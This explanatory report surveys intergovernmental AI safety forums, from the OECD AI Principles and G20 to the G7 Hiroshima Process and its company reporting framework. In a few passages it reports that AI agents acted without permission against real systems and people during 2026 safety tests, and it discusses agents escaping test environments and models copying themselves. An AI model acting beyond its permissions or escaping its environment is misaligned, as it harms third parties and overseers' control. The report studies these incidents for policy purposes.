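# Intergovernmental AI safety forums and the part played by states that do not lead in AI

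## What the forums are, and which states count as non-leading

Intergovernmental AI safety forums are the meetings and standing bodies in which governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and try to agree on a response. Some are older groups that added AI to their agendas: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies; the G20, a group of large economies; and the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies. Others are new, including a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI at the United Nations (UN).

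Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Most governments at these meetings therefore hope to influence technology built in other countries, and it is far from obvious that taking part gives them that influence.

### Why governments treat frontier AI as an international matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many kinds of task. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A system that met that description in 2023 would be well behind the frontier now.

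The same governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A developer largely determines a model's abilities during training, and every product that other firms build on it inherits those abilities. For instance, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, both of which the developer controls. If it can, users can produce the material in any country where the model is available.

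AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human oversight, add a more direct route for harm to cross borders, because an agent with internet access can reach systems and people outside the country that is testing it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events over ten test runs.

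Safeguards also work less well outside the places where they were developed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from around the world, notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Its example of a threat that a distant developer might miss is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile-money platforms. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, it can no longer see or stop misuse.

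Not every AI question needs a summit. A government can regulate how its own hospitals and banks use a model without asking anyone abroad. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks states without a frontier developer should put their effort into this kind of regulation. But such a state mostly can't examine or change the model itself alone. Schwab and colleagues describe the developers as companies the state "cannot license or tax". According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model even if a developer handed one over.

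### How few countries build it

The panel counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The United States and China therefore produced about 88 percent of the total. "Notable" is a looser label than "frontier", so the count probably overstates the rest of the world's share of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues used a stricter test from a Californian law, which asks whether a developer has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, the best-known developers outside the two leading countries, were both below that threshold on published estimates as of July 2026.

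Computing power is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. The UN panel, which looked only at the 500 largest known clusters, reports 75, 15 and 10 percent. Counting by location may understate American influence, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, wherever it is located.

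Some of the stages of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers are outside both leading countries. The panel names ASML in Europe, which makes the lithography machines for advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia, which makes the chips. Each holds 80 percent or more of its market. A state can therefore be far from building a frontier model and still host a company that frontier developers cannot do without.

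Private firms produced 91 percent of 2025's notable models. These firms largely decide what safeguards to use and when a model is too dangerous to release. Even the American and Chinese governments have to act through companies, which is why some forums have sought promises from developers as well as states.

### Leading states, middle powers and the Global Majority

The leading states are the United States and China. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) uses "leading AI nations" or "frontier AI powers" for much the same idea. Grouping the two countries together hides a large gap between them. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026) put American private investment in AI at 23 times China's, though the true gap is probably smaller because Chinese government funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

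Every other state is non-leading, including the United Kingdom and Japan as well as the poorest countries. The term describes a state's place in AI development, not its general importance. The European Union (EU), which sits in several forums alongside its own members, also counts as non-leading.

A middle power is a non-leading state with enough wealth, expertise or diplomatic weight that it could plausibly affect outcomes. Whether it does is a separate matter. Nobody has settled where the category begins and ends, and writers on AI use at least two competing criteria:

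- Wealth. Leicht applies the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.
- Position in the AI industry. Schwab and colleagues apply it to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some hold over how companies deploy their models.

The choice of criterion changes which states are in the group. Kenya and Nigeria qualify on the industrial criterion, because they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, but they don't qualify on the wealth criterion. France and Canada currently qualify on both, but France would leave the group on the industrial criterion as soon as Mistral trained a large enough model, even if French diplomacy stayed the same. Schwab and colleagues also scored their sample on economic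 weight, diplomacy, computing resources and other measures. The scores ran from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France with no gap wider than 0.55, so there is no natural cut-off.

Scholars of international relations disagreed about how to define a middle power long before AI. Teo (2023), in *The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour*, finds no standard definition but three approaches, based on material capabilities, identity or behaviour. A policy brief from CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, describes the behavioural approach, which counts a state as a middle power if it acts like one, chiefly by building coalitions around particular problems. This approach is poorly suited to a study of influence, because if only active coalition-builders count as middle powers, the finding that middle powers are active in AI forums is true by definition. Robertson and Carr, in *Is anyone a middle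 power?*, doubt that the concept still fits any state.

Jordaan (2003) divided middle powers into traditional ones, such as Australia, Canada and Norway, and emerging ones, such as Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa. The emerging ones also belong to the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, where most people live. Many sources call these countries the "Global South". Okolo and Raji define "Global Majority" more narrowly, by a history of economic marginalisation and of racial classification, which would leave out a country like Japan. They include China, but this report counts it as a leading state because it builds frontier models.

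### Clubs, invited summits and universal bodies

A closed club has a fixed membership, and its members decide who else may join or attend. The G7, the G20 and the OECD are closed clubs. A small group can often agree quickly, but states outside it have no say in the agreed text. Those states may include a leading one, such as China, which belongs to the G20 but not to the G7 or the OECD.

An invited summit has no members. The host government chooses the guests and the theme, which gives it unusual control over the agenda for a couple of days. Every host in the AI summit series so far has been a non-leading state, and so is Switzerland, the next host. Continuity is weak because a new host can change the subject.

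Universal bodies, which admit every state, are the only forums in which the poorest countries take part by right. In the UN General Assembly, each member has one vote, whether or not it has an AI laboratory. However, the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, and the scientific panel it created may inform policy but not prescribe it.

The Council of Europe, a regional human-rights organisation of 46 states, doesn't fit this scheme neatly because it let some outside states help negotiate its AI treaty.

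Companies, universities and campaign groups attend many of these meetings, but Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide how to carry it out. This is true of the documents but less true of the technology, where firms decide what to train and when to release it.

### What a promise obliges anyone to do

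The forums have produced four main kinds of result.

| Result | Who makes the promise | What follows in law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Governments | No legal duty; each government decides how to apply a general standard | OECD AI Principles (2019) |
| Declaration | Governments | No legal duty; governments endorse shared aims and sometimes next steps | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
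| Voluntary commitment | Usually companies | No legal penalty for breaking it, though a firm's reputation may suffer | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (2024) |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | A duty under international law once the treaty is in force | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) |

Lawyers call the first three soft law. How soft depends on the wording, and the Bletchley Declaration is typical. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The text sets no deadlines for developers and doesn't require governments to spend any particular sum, so it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken these promises.

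A treaty that neither leading state ratifies has little effect on frontier developers, except where they do business in countries that have ratified it. Treaties also reach companies mainly through national law, and there is little national law on these models. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found across their twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated.

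People who work on AI policy disagree about how much this matters. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner who argues that voluntary commitments can, over time, become common tests, technical standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, are more doubtful. They think real coordination will remain out of reach while private firms hold the data on what models can do and international institutions cannot enforce rules, and that it may take a cross-border AI crisis to change that. The best available evidence on this disagreement is the record since 2019.

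### From 2019 to Geneva 2027, and three tests

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted its own in Osaka that June. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, followed with a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. In 2023 the G7 launched its Hiroshima Process, the UN set up an advisory body on AI, and the Bletchley Park summit met in November. The Seoul summit met in May 2024, and the Council of Europe's convention and the UN's Global Digital Compact followed in September. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, the Paris summit met in February, and the General Assembly established the UN panel and the Global Dialogue that August. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. The G7 met at Évian in June, and the UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, according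 to UNRIC's *AI explained* (2026), and the World AI Conference began in Shanghai on 17 July. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027.

Three tests make these very different events comparable: who was in the room, what they promised, and what anyone did afterwards.

Governments take part in these forums to different degrees. A government may help draft a text or arrive after it is finished, and it may attend only once. Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant collaborations, despite the large number of initiatives.

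A promise is easier to judge when it specifies who will do what, and by what date. Many of the texts leave out at least one of these details, and in those cases it is fair to conclude that governments agreed on a general direction and left the rest open.

Judging a forum by what happened afterwards is the hardest test to apply. A new institute, a published report or a change in how a company tests its models is easy to see, but it is hard to show that the forum caused it. A government may use a summit to announce something it had already planned, and a company may promise in public what it already does in private. The evidence is most convincing when a government or company acted after the meeting, made some sacrifice to do so, and had shown no sign beforehand that it would.

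## The OECD AI Principles and the G20, 2019 to 2027

The OECD began studying AI in 2016. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy decided to form a group of experts to identify principles that might lead people to trust and adopt AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft recommendation and approved it in March. On 22 May 2019 ministers of the member states adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly known as the OECD AI Principles. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

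A year is quick for an international text, and the OECD's closed membership probably helped.

### What the Principles ask for

The Recommendation sets out five values for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
- Human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Organisations should treat people fairly, protect their privacy and build in safeguards such as human oversight.
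- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in bad conditions.
- Accountability. Organisations should keep track of the data and decisions behind a system and manage its risks at every stage of its life.

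It also recommends that governments do five things: invest in AI research, help build the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with other countries.

Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" soften many of these clauses. The ministers set no deadlines and didn't single out the most capable models for extra care. The text isn't binding, but the OECD expects governments that accept it to do their best to carry it out.

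Natorski cites the Recommendation's preamble as an example of technological determinism. The preamble describes AI's effects as "pervasive" and likely to grow. If governments assume that AI will spread whatever they do, they discuss how to manage it and hardly consider whether anyone should build a particular system.

### How other countries joined, and what changed in 2024

Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the Recommendation by accepting its text as it stands. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) listed the first adherents as the 36 OECD members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023, Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had also adhered from outside the OECD, bringing the total to 46, and Colombia and Costa Rica had become OECD members. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, becoming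 one of ten non-members to have done so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

Egypt was the only African country among the 46. Okolo and Raji object that the OECD's principles and other frameworks from wealthy countries are spreading without the involvement of most Global Majority states. They worry that this will widen existing inequalities, and they suggest what other authors might have written. Unlike the OECD text, the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 has a category for risks to African values, which includes the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

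The OECD Council updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the rest of the Recommendation in May 2024, largely because of generative AI. The Council added material on disinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and AI's environmental effects, and asked companies to work with their suppliers and users to manage risk.

The most important addition for frontier AI is a safety clause. People should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Many researchers who worry about loss of control would want the same thing. But the clause applies only "as appropriate", and the ministers didn't say who should check that these controls work.

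### How a definition entered European law

The OECD's greatest legal effect has come from its definition of an AI system. Since November 2023 it has defined one as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input what to produce. The result may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or "content" such as text and images, and it must be able to affect the physical world or a virtual setting. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software that only follows rules written by a programmer. The Council included "content" to make clear that generative models count. It also specified that a system's objectives may be implicit, which covers a system that learns its goal from training data without anyone having written it down.

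EU negotiators agreed on their AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD settled this wording. The OECD (2024) reported in its five-year review of the Recommendation that the Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had both adopted the new definition. A committee with no power to make law had thus written a basic term of binding legislation. The definition helps determine which products the Act covers, so a company that sells software in the EU has to apply it wherever the company is based.

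This is good evidence of influence, but the idea did not have far to spread. Twenty-two of the OECD's 38 members are EU states, and the EU itself takes part in the OECD's work, so European governments helped shape both texts. The OECD added the agreement of the United States, Japan and others to the same wording.

### Did governments carry out the Principles?

In the same review, the OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherents had one and three more were writing theirs. The OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and the adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies drew on the Principles. Denmark and Ireland put the Principles into their guidance for public bodies.

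These figures are weak evidence of the Principles' influence. National officials report their own governments' initiatives in a survey that the OECD sends out twice a year, and the OECD matches each initiative to a principle. One of the principles is investing in AI research, so almost any government with an AI policy will have an initiative that matches. Governments also had other reasons to write AI strategies in these years, chiefly economic competition. Some officials named the Principles as a source, which is stronger evidence, although citing a text is easy for a government.

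In response to a questionnaire that the OECD sent out in December 2023, some adherents said that the Principles' values were so general and wide-ranging that they struggled to put them into practice. Others lacked technical knowledge or money. Several thought that the Principles could not control AI's risks without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether they were effective against the risks of frontier systems. The sample was small (only 17 respondents answered the question about AI's opportunities, for example), but the respondents were governments with no obvious reason to embarrass the OECD.

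Their complaint leads to a more basic objection, that texts of this kind are too general to test compliance against. If officials can't tell what a principle requires of them, nobody else can show that they have broken it.

The OECD's reply is that it kept the Principles general on purpose. It wanted a standard that governments could implement but that was also "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and in 2024 it judged the Recommendation still fit for purpose overall. It puts the detail into separate guidance, which it can update more easily:

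- A catalogue of more than 700 tools and methods for making AI trustworthy.
- A framework for classifying AI systems, which the US standards agency used in its own guidance on AI risk.
- Guidance for multinational companies on checking for AI-related harm, published in February 2026. According to AlgeriaTech, every OECD member, 17 partner governments and the EU backed it.
- An index of how far each country has got in implementing the Recommendation, which the OECD describes in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026).

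The OECD also runs a reporting framework for AI companies on behalf of the G7.

This answers the complaint about practicality better than the objection about failure. All of the guidance is voluntary. The index could show that a government is lagging, but the government would face no penalty beyond a poor score. Formal reviews are also infrequent for a technology that changes within months. The OECD's committee must report again within five years of the 2024 revision and at least every ten years after that.

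### Defining and counting AI incidents

The OECD's work on AI incidents shows what a general standard can lead to. Governments can't learn from each other's accidents if each records different things, so the OECD asked a group of experts to write common definitions, which it published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human and other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

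In July 2026, AI agents acted without permission against real systems during tests, which shows why the distinction between hazards and incidents is useful. An agent that breaks out of its test environment but is stopped before it does damage has created a hazard. If it had deleted a stranger's files, that would be an incident. A government that counted only incidents would overlook near misses, which are often the best warning.

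The OECD also compiles a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards from news reports. It chose this method because organisations leave many incidents undisclosed, but journalists don't hear about all of these incidents. The monitor is therefore likely to be weakest on failures inside AI companies. Filling that gap would require a duty to report, which the OECD can't impose.

### The Global Partnership on AI

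While the OECD was drafting its Principles, Canada and France were planning a separate body, which they announced in December 2018 as the International Panel on AI. It began work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brought experts together for research and pilot projects. The OECD hosted it from the start. Its fifteen founding members were the EU, all seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia.

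Most of these governments were paying for two sets of meetings on much the same subject. In July 2024, at a GPAI summit that India chaired in New Delhi, the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work and kept the GPAI name. The OECD then counted 44 member countries, made up of its own 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. The EU also takes part.

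The six countries from outside the OECD gained a vote in GPAI, whereas a non-member that adheres to the OECD Recommendation accepts a text that others wrote. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, GPAI's members take part "on equal footing". They all sit in a plenary that meets twice a year, approves the work programme, endorses policy papers and decides by consensus who may join, so Senegal has the same formal say in these matters as the United States.

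A new member has to adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. It also pays €20,000 a year, which is a small fee for a government. Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that existing members don't apply the human-rights condition very strictly. Finding the experts may be the hardest part for a poor country. Senegal is still the only African member. Egypt adhered to the Recommendation years ago but has not joined.

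GPAI gives these countries influence over a research programme but not over frontier developers. Unlike the G20, the partnership can't bring the two leading states together, because China is not a member.

### Osaka, where China and Russia accepted the OECD's text

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. At the Osaka summit in late June, about five weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, leaders welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles based on that Recommendation.

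Six G20 countries had not adhered to the OECD text: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In Osaka they accepted its values without having helped to write them. The agreement was an early case of the two leading states in AI, the United States and China, endorsing the same text on the subject. Japan, a non-leading state, had arranged it.

Wider agreement came with a weaker commitment. In June 2019, G20 ministers supported the five values but only took note of the recommendations to governments. The G20 has no permanent staff to follow up, and endorsing its version didn't make a country an OECD adherent. The Chinese and Russian governments could therefore endorse "human rights and democratic values" in AI without expecting to change anything at home.

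### What India, Brazil and South Africa added

The country that holds the G20 presidency sets the agenda for a year and leads the drafting of the leaders' declaration, which all the other members normally have to agree to. After the Osaka summit, AI stayed a minor item under Saudi Arabia, Italy and Indonesia. The next three hosts, all large Global Majority countries, gave it more attention.

India's main digital project in 2023 was digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for functions such as identity and payments. In their New Delhi declaration that September, two months before the Bletchley Park summit, the G20 leaders reaffirmed the 2019 AI principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governance that would take account of the risks. They said nothing about testing frontier models.

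Brazil was more concerned with inequality, jobs and the reliability of information online. In Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, G20 leaders acknowledged that AI could threaten workers' rights and well-being, and recognised the UN's role in international cooperation on AI. The reference to the UN was useful to countries outside the OECD and the G7.

Of the G20 presidencies, South Africa's in 2025 went furthest on AI. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, and leaders welcomed a voluntary AI for Africa initiative to improve the continent's access to computing power, skills and data. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and Argentina attended but said it could not endorse the declaration. The other members adopted it without the support of either country.

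Continuity was better among ministers. The G20 research ministers (2025), meeting under South Africa's presidency, repeated a promise about the responsible and ethical use of science and technology made at the previous year's meeting in Manaus, Brazil. They also called for more research capacity in developing countries.

Across these three years, the hosts shifted the G20's attention from how AI should behave to who benefits from it, a real achievement in agenda-setting. But none of the three leaders' declarations included any specific request to the companies that build frontier models. The general text of 2019 carried over most easily from one year to the next.

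### The United States in the chair

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and cut back the agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, cited sources who said Washington had hollowed it out. AI remained on the agenda, and in September the US government invited ministers to a two-day meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

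The United States aimed to stop new institutions before anyone could propose them. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that a White House official had set out this position just before the meeting. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation against safety and public trust. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were due to attend in person, and Elon Musk by video. That week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

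On 2 September the G20 ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, governments should apply their "existing sector-specific regulatory approaches" (quoted in MeriTalk) to new technologies where appropriate, and write new rules only for what is truly novel. The non-binding document also discourages new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The ministers also issued a longer statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists its six themes, none of which is safety: pro-innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, workforce skills, intellectual property, technical standards, and supply chains.

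Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said "all 20 countries" had agreed. This count is loose. As IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) notes, the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and President Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. Still, China, Russia and the EU all accepted a text the United States had proposed.

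The Carolina Principles were vague enough for Europe to accept, as the 2019 principles had been for China. The EU's AI Act was already in force, and the words "where appropriate" allow the EU to keep it. Agreement didn't mean enthusiasm, though. Nine days later, a Chinese state-run news site published a commentary by 申 (2026), *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算*, whose title accuses the United States of hiding self-interest behind the principles.

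Some of the older language survived. In a separate text on AI and prosperity, the ministers of the G20 (2026) acknowledged the importance of international cooperation and named the G20 AI Principles. In their main statement, as published by the G20, they also described sector-specific regulation as "risk-based". A later host could build on these phrases, but the United States still got most of what it wanted.

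The G20 leaders have not yet held their 2026 summit, which Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists for 14 and 15 December.

### The British plan for 2027

The United Kingdom has the next G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it for nearly the opposite purpose. In September 2026, less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, he said that he would seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain acting as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). He then told the UN General Assembly that the G20 would work on AI safety standards in 2027 (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*, 2026).

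In November, Burnham explained the plan to *The Economist*. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of the interview, reports that Britain hopes to mediate between the United States and China, relying on its AI Security Institute's research. Burnham admitted that designing controls both countries would accept would not be easy.

In outline, the proposal, now called the Manchester Compact, would call for humans to be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, for developers or governments to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). The first two ideas have a basis in the OECD's 2024 clause on overriding a system that misbehaves and its common definition of an incident. Independent checks would be a bigger step, since neither the OECD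 nor the G20 has asked governments to require them.

Britain has something to offer as a mediator because its institute tests frontier models, which few other governments can do. Britain also did not join a call for mandatory testing that leaders and ministers from 21 countries published in September, as Stanciuc reported. This may make it look less partisan in Washington, but it leaves Burnham without a ready-made group of supporters.

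The G20's need for consensus is the harder problem, because a British draft that requires independent checks would need the agreement of an American government that has just persuaded the same countries to avoid new AI bodies. The Carolina Principles leave one opening because they allow new rules for novel problems. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, gave the example of commercial drones, which existing aviation rules were not designed for. Burnham could argue that the same is true of AI agents that escape their tests, but the Trump administration might not accept that argument.

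As of early December 2026 there is no agreed text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news site's account of reporting by *Politico*, describes four principles for oversight, American reservations, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within the British side and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", a phrase usually used for groups that act without everyone's consent. Such a group could adopt stricter rules than the full G20, but if the United States or China stayed out, the rules would not cover many of the developers they were meant for. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

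## The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

The G7 has fewer governments to persuade than the G20, and it does not include China. Japan made use of this during its G7 presidency in 2023. When the leaders met in Hiroshima that May, about six months after ChatGPT's release, they told their ministers to start work on generative AI. By October this work, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct, which the leaders welcomed in a joint statement, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025).

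### Eleven principles and a code

Both documents are for organisations that develop advanced AI, and both are voluntary. The eleven principles state aims, and the code turns each of them into an action with more detail on how to carry it out. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft questionnaire for companies, goes through the code action by action. In brief, developers should:

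1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using independent testers as well as their own staff;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse once a system is in use;
3. publish what each system can do, what it can't, and what it is suitable for;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society;
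5. write, follow and disclose policies for managing risk;
6. protect their models, including the weights, from thieves and disloyal insiders;
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on safety and on harm to society;
9. give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, disease and education;
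10. support international technical standards;
11. check the data they train on, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code is much more specific than the OECD Principles of 2019. Its first action lists dangers to examine, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. But the code sets no threshold at which a developer should stop. Companies did not make promises about thresholds until the Seoul summit the following year.

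### How a company reports

At first, the G7 governments had no way of knowing whether anyone followed the code. Italy took up this problem during its 2024 presidency. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor compliance with the code, and the OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in ten countries. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI helped to design the framework, so some of the companies that would answer the questions had helped to write them. Several research bodies and SaferAI, a European non-profit, also helped with the design.

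The framework opened in February 2025. A company that wants to take part commits to the code and fills in the questionnaire online. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing those risks and keeping systems secure;
- telling the public about advanced systems;
- internal governance and the handling of incidents;
- marking AI-generated content;
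- research on safety;
- work that benefits people more widely.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has left nothing blank and that its links work. They can also ask for supporting information, which stays private. They then publish the report in full, without assessing whether its contents are true or adequate.

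In return, the OECD lists the company and its logo on a public page, with a warning that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD can remove a company that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. But if a developer falsely claimed that outside experts test all its models, the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee.

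### Who reported, and what the answers were worth

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists who submitted them. Seven were from Japanese companies. The American companies included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and the remaining reports came from Germany, Canada, Korea, Romania and Israel, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. None of the 19 came from Britain, France or Italy, although Italy's presidency had commissioned the framework. There were also none from xAI, any Chinese developer, or Meta and Mistral AI, which had helped to design the framework.

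*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also lists Amazon, Hitachi and the Japanese firm ABEJA in its table of first-round submissions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a final count of 25.

The OECD analysed 20 of these reports in 2025 and summarised the results in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Several found reporting useful because their engineers, lawyers and executives had to agree on who was responsible for what.

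The reports are harder for an outsider to use. The definition of advanced AI was broad enough to include both OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, so many of the answers are difficult to compare. Participants also strongly objected to any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honest companies. They have a point, since a firm that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But without some comparison, a government can't use the reports to tell which developer is more careful.

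Brookings, the American think tank that published the study by Bogen and colleagues, is more positive. It suggests that the framework can be an important advance in international AI governance because companies can learn from each other's practices and business customers can compare suppliers. This may be right, but none of the OECD's ten main findings is that a company delayed a model or added a safeguard because of the code.

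Version 2.0, launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, deals with some of the complaints. It has separate questions for model developers, firms that build applications and firms that only use AI, and it covers agents. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to report under it, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not listed. Many of the organisations were French, including the Paris transport operator RATP, whereas Japanese firms had been prominent in the first round. Companies may be most likely to report when their own government is promoting the scheme.

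A pledge does not mean that an organisation has submitted a report. The second round is still open, and the OECD published a report from By My Side Labs, a Korean organisation, as recently as 19 November. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September.

### What the Friends Group can decide

Countries outside the G7 can associate themselves with the Hiroshima AI Process by joining its Friends Group. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the group at the OECD in May 2024 with about 50 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined during 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By March 2026 the group had 66 members, including Japan,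 and 38 companies and other organisations had joined an associated Partners' Community.

A member declares its support for the "spirit" of the process but takes on no legal duty and gains no vote on the code. The action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) consists of workshops, training, shared information and studies of how the code fits with other rules, all voluntary. The plan has no procedure for members to propose changes to the code or the questionnaire.

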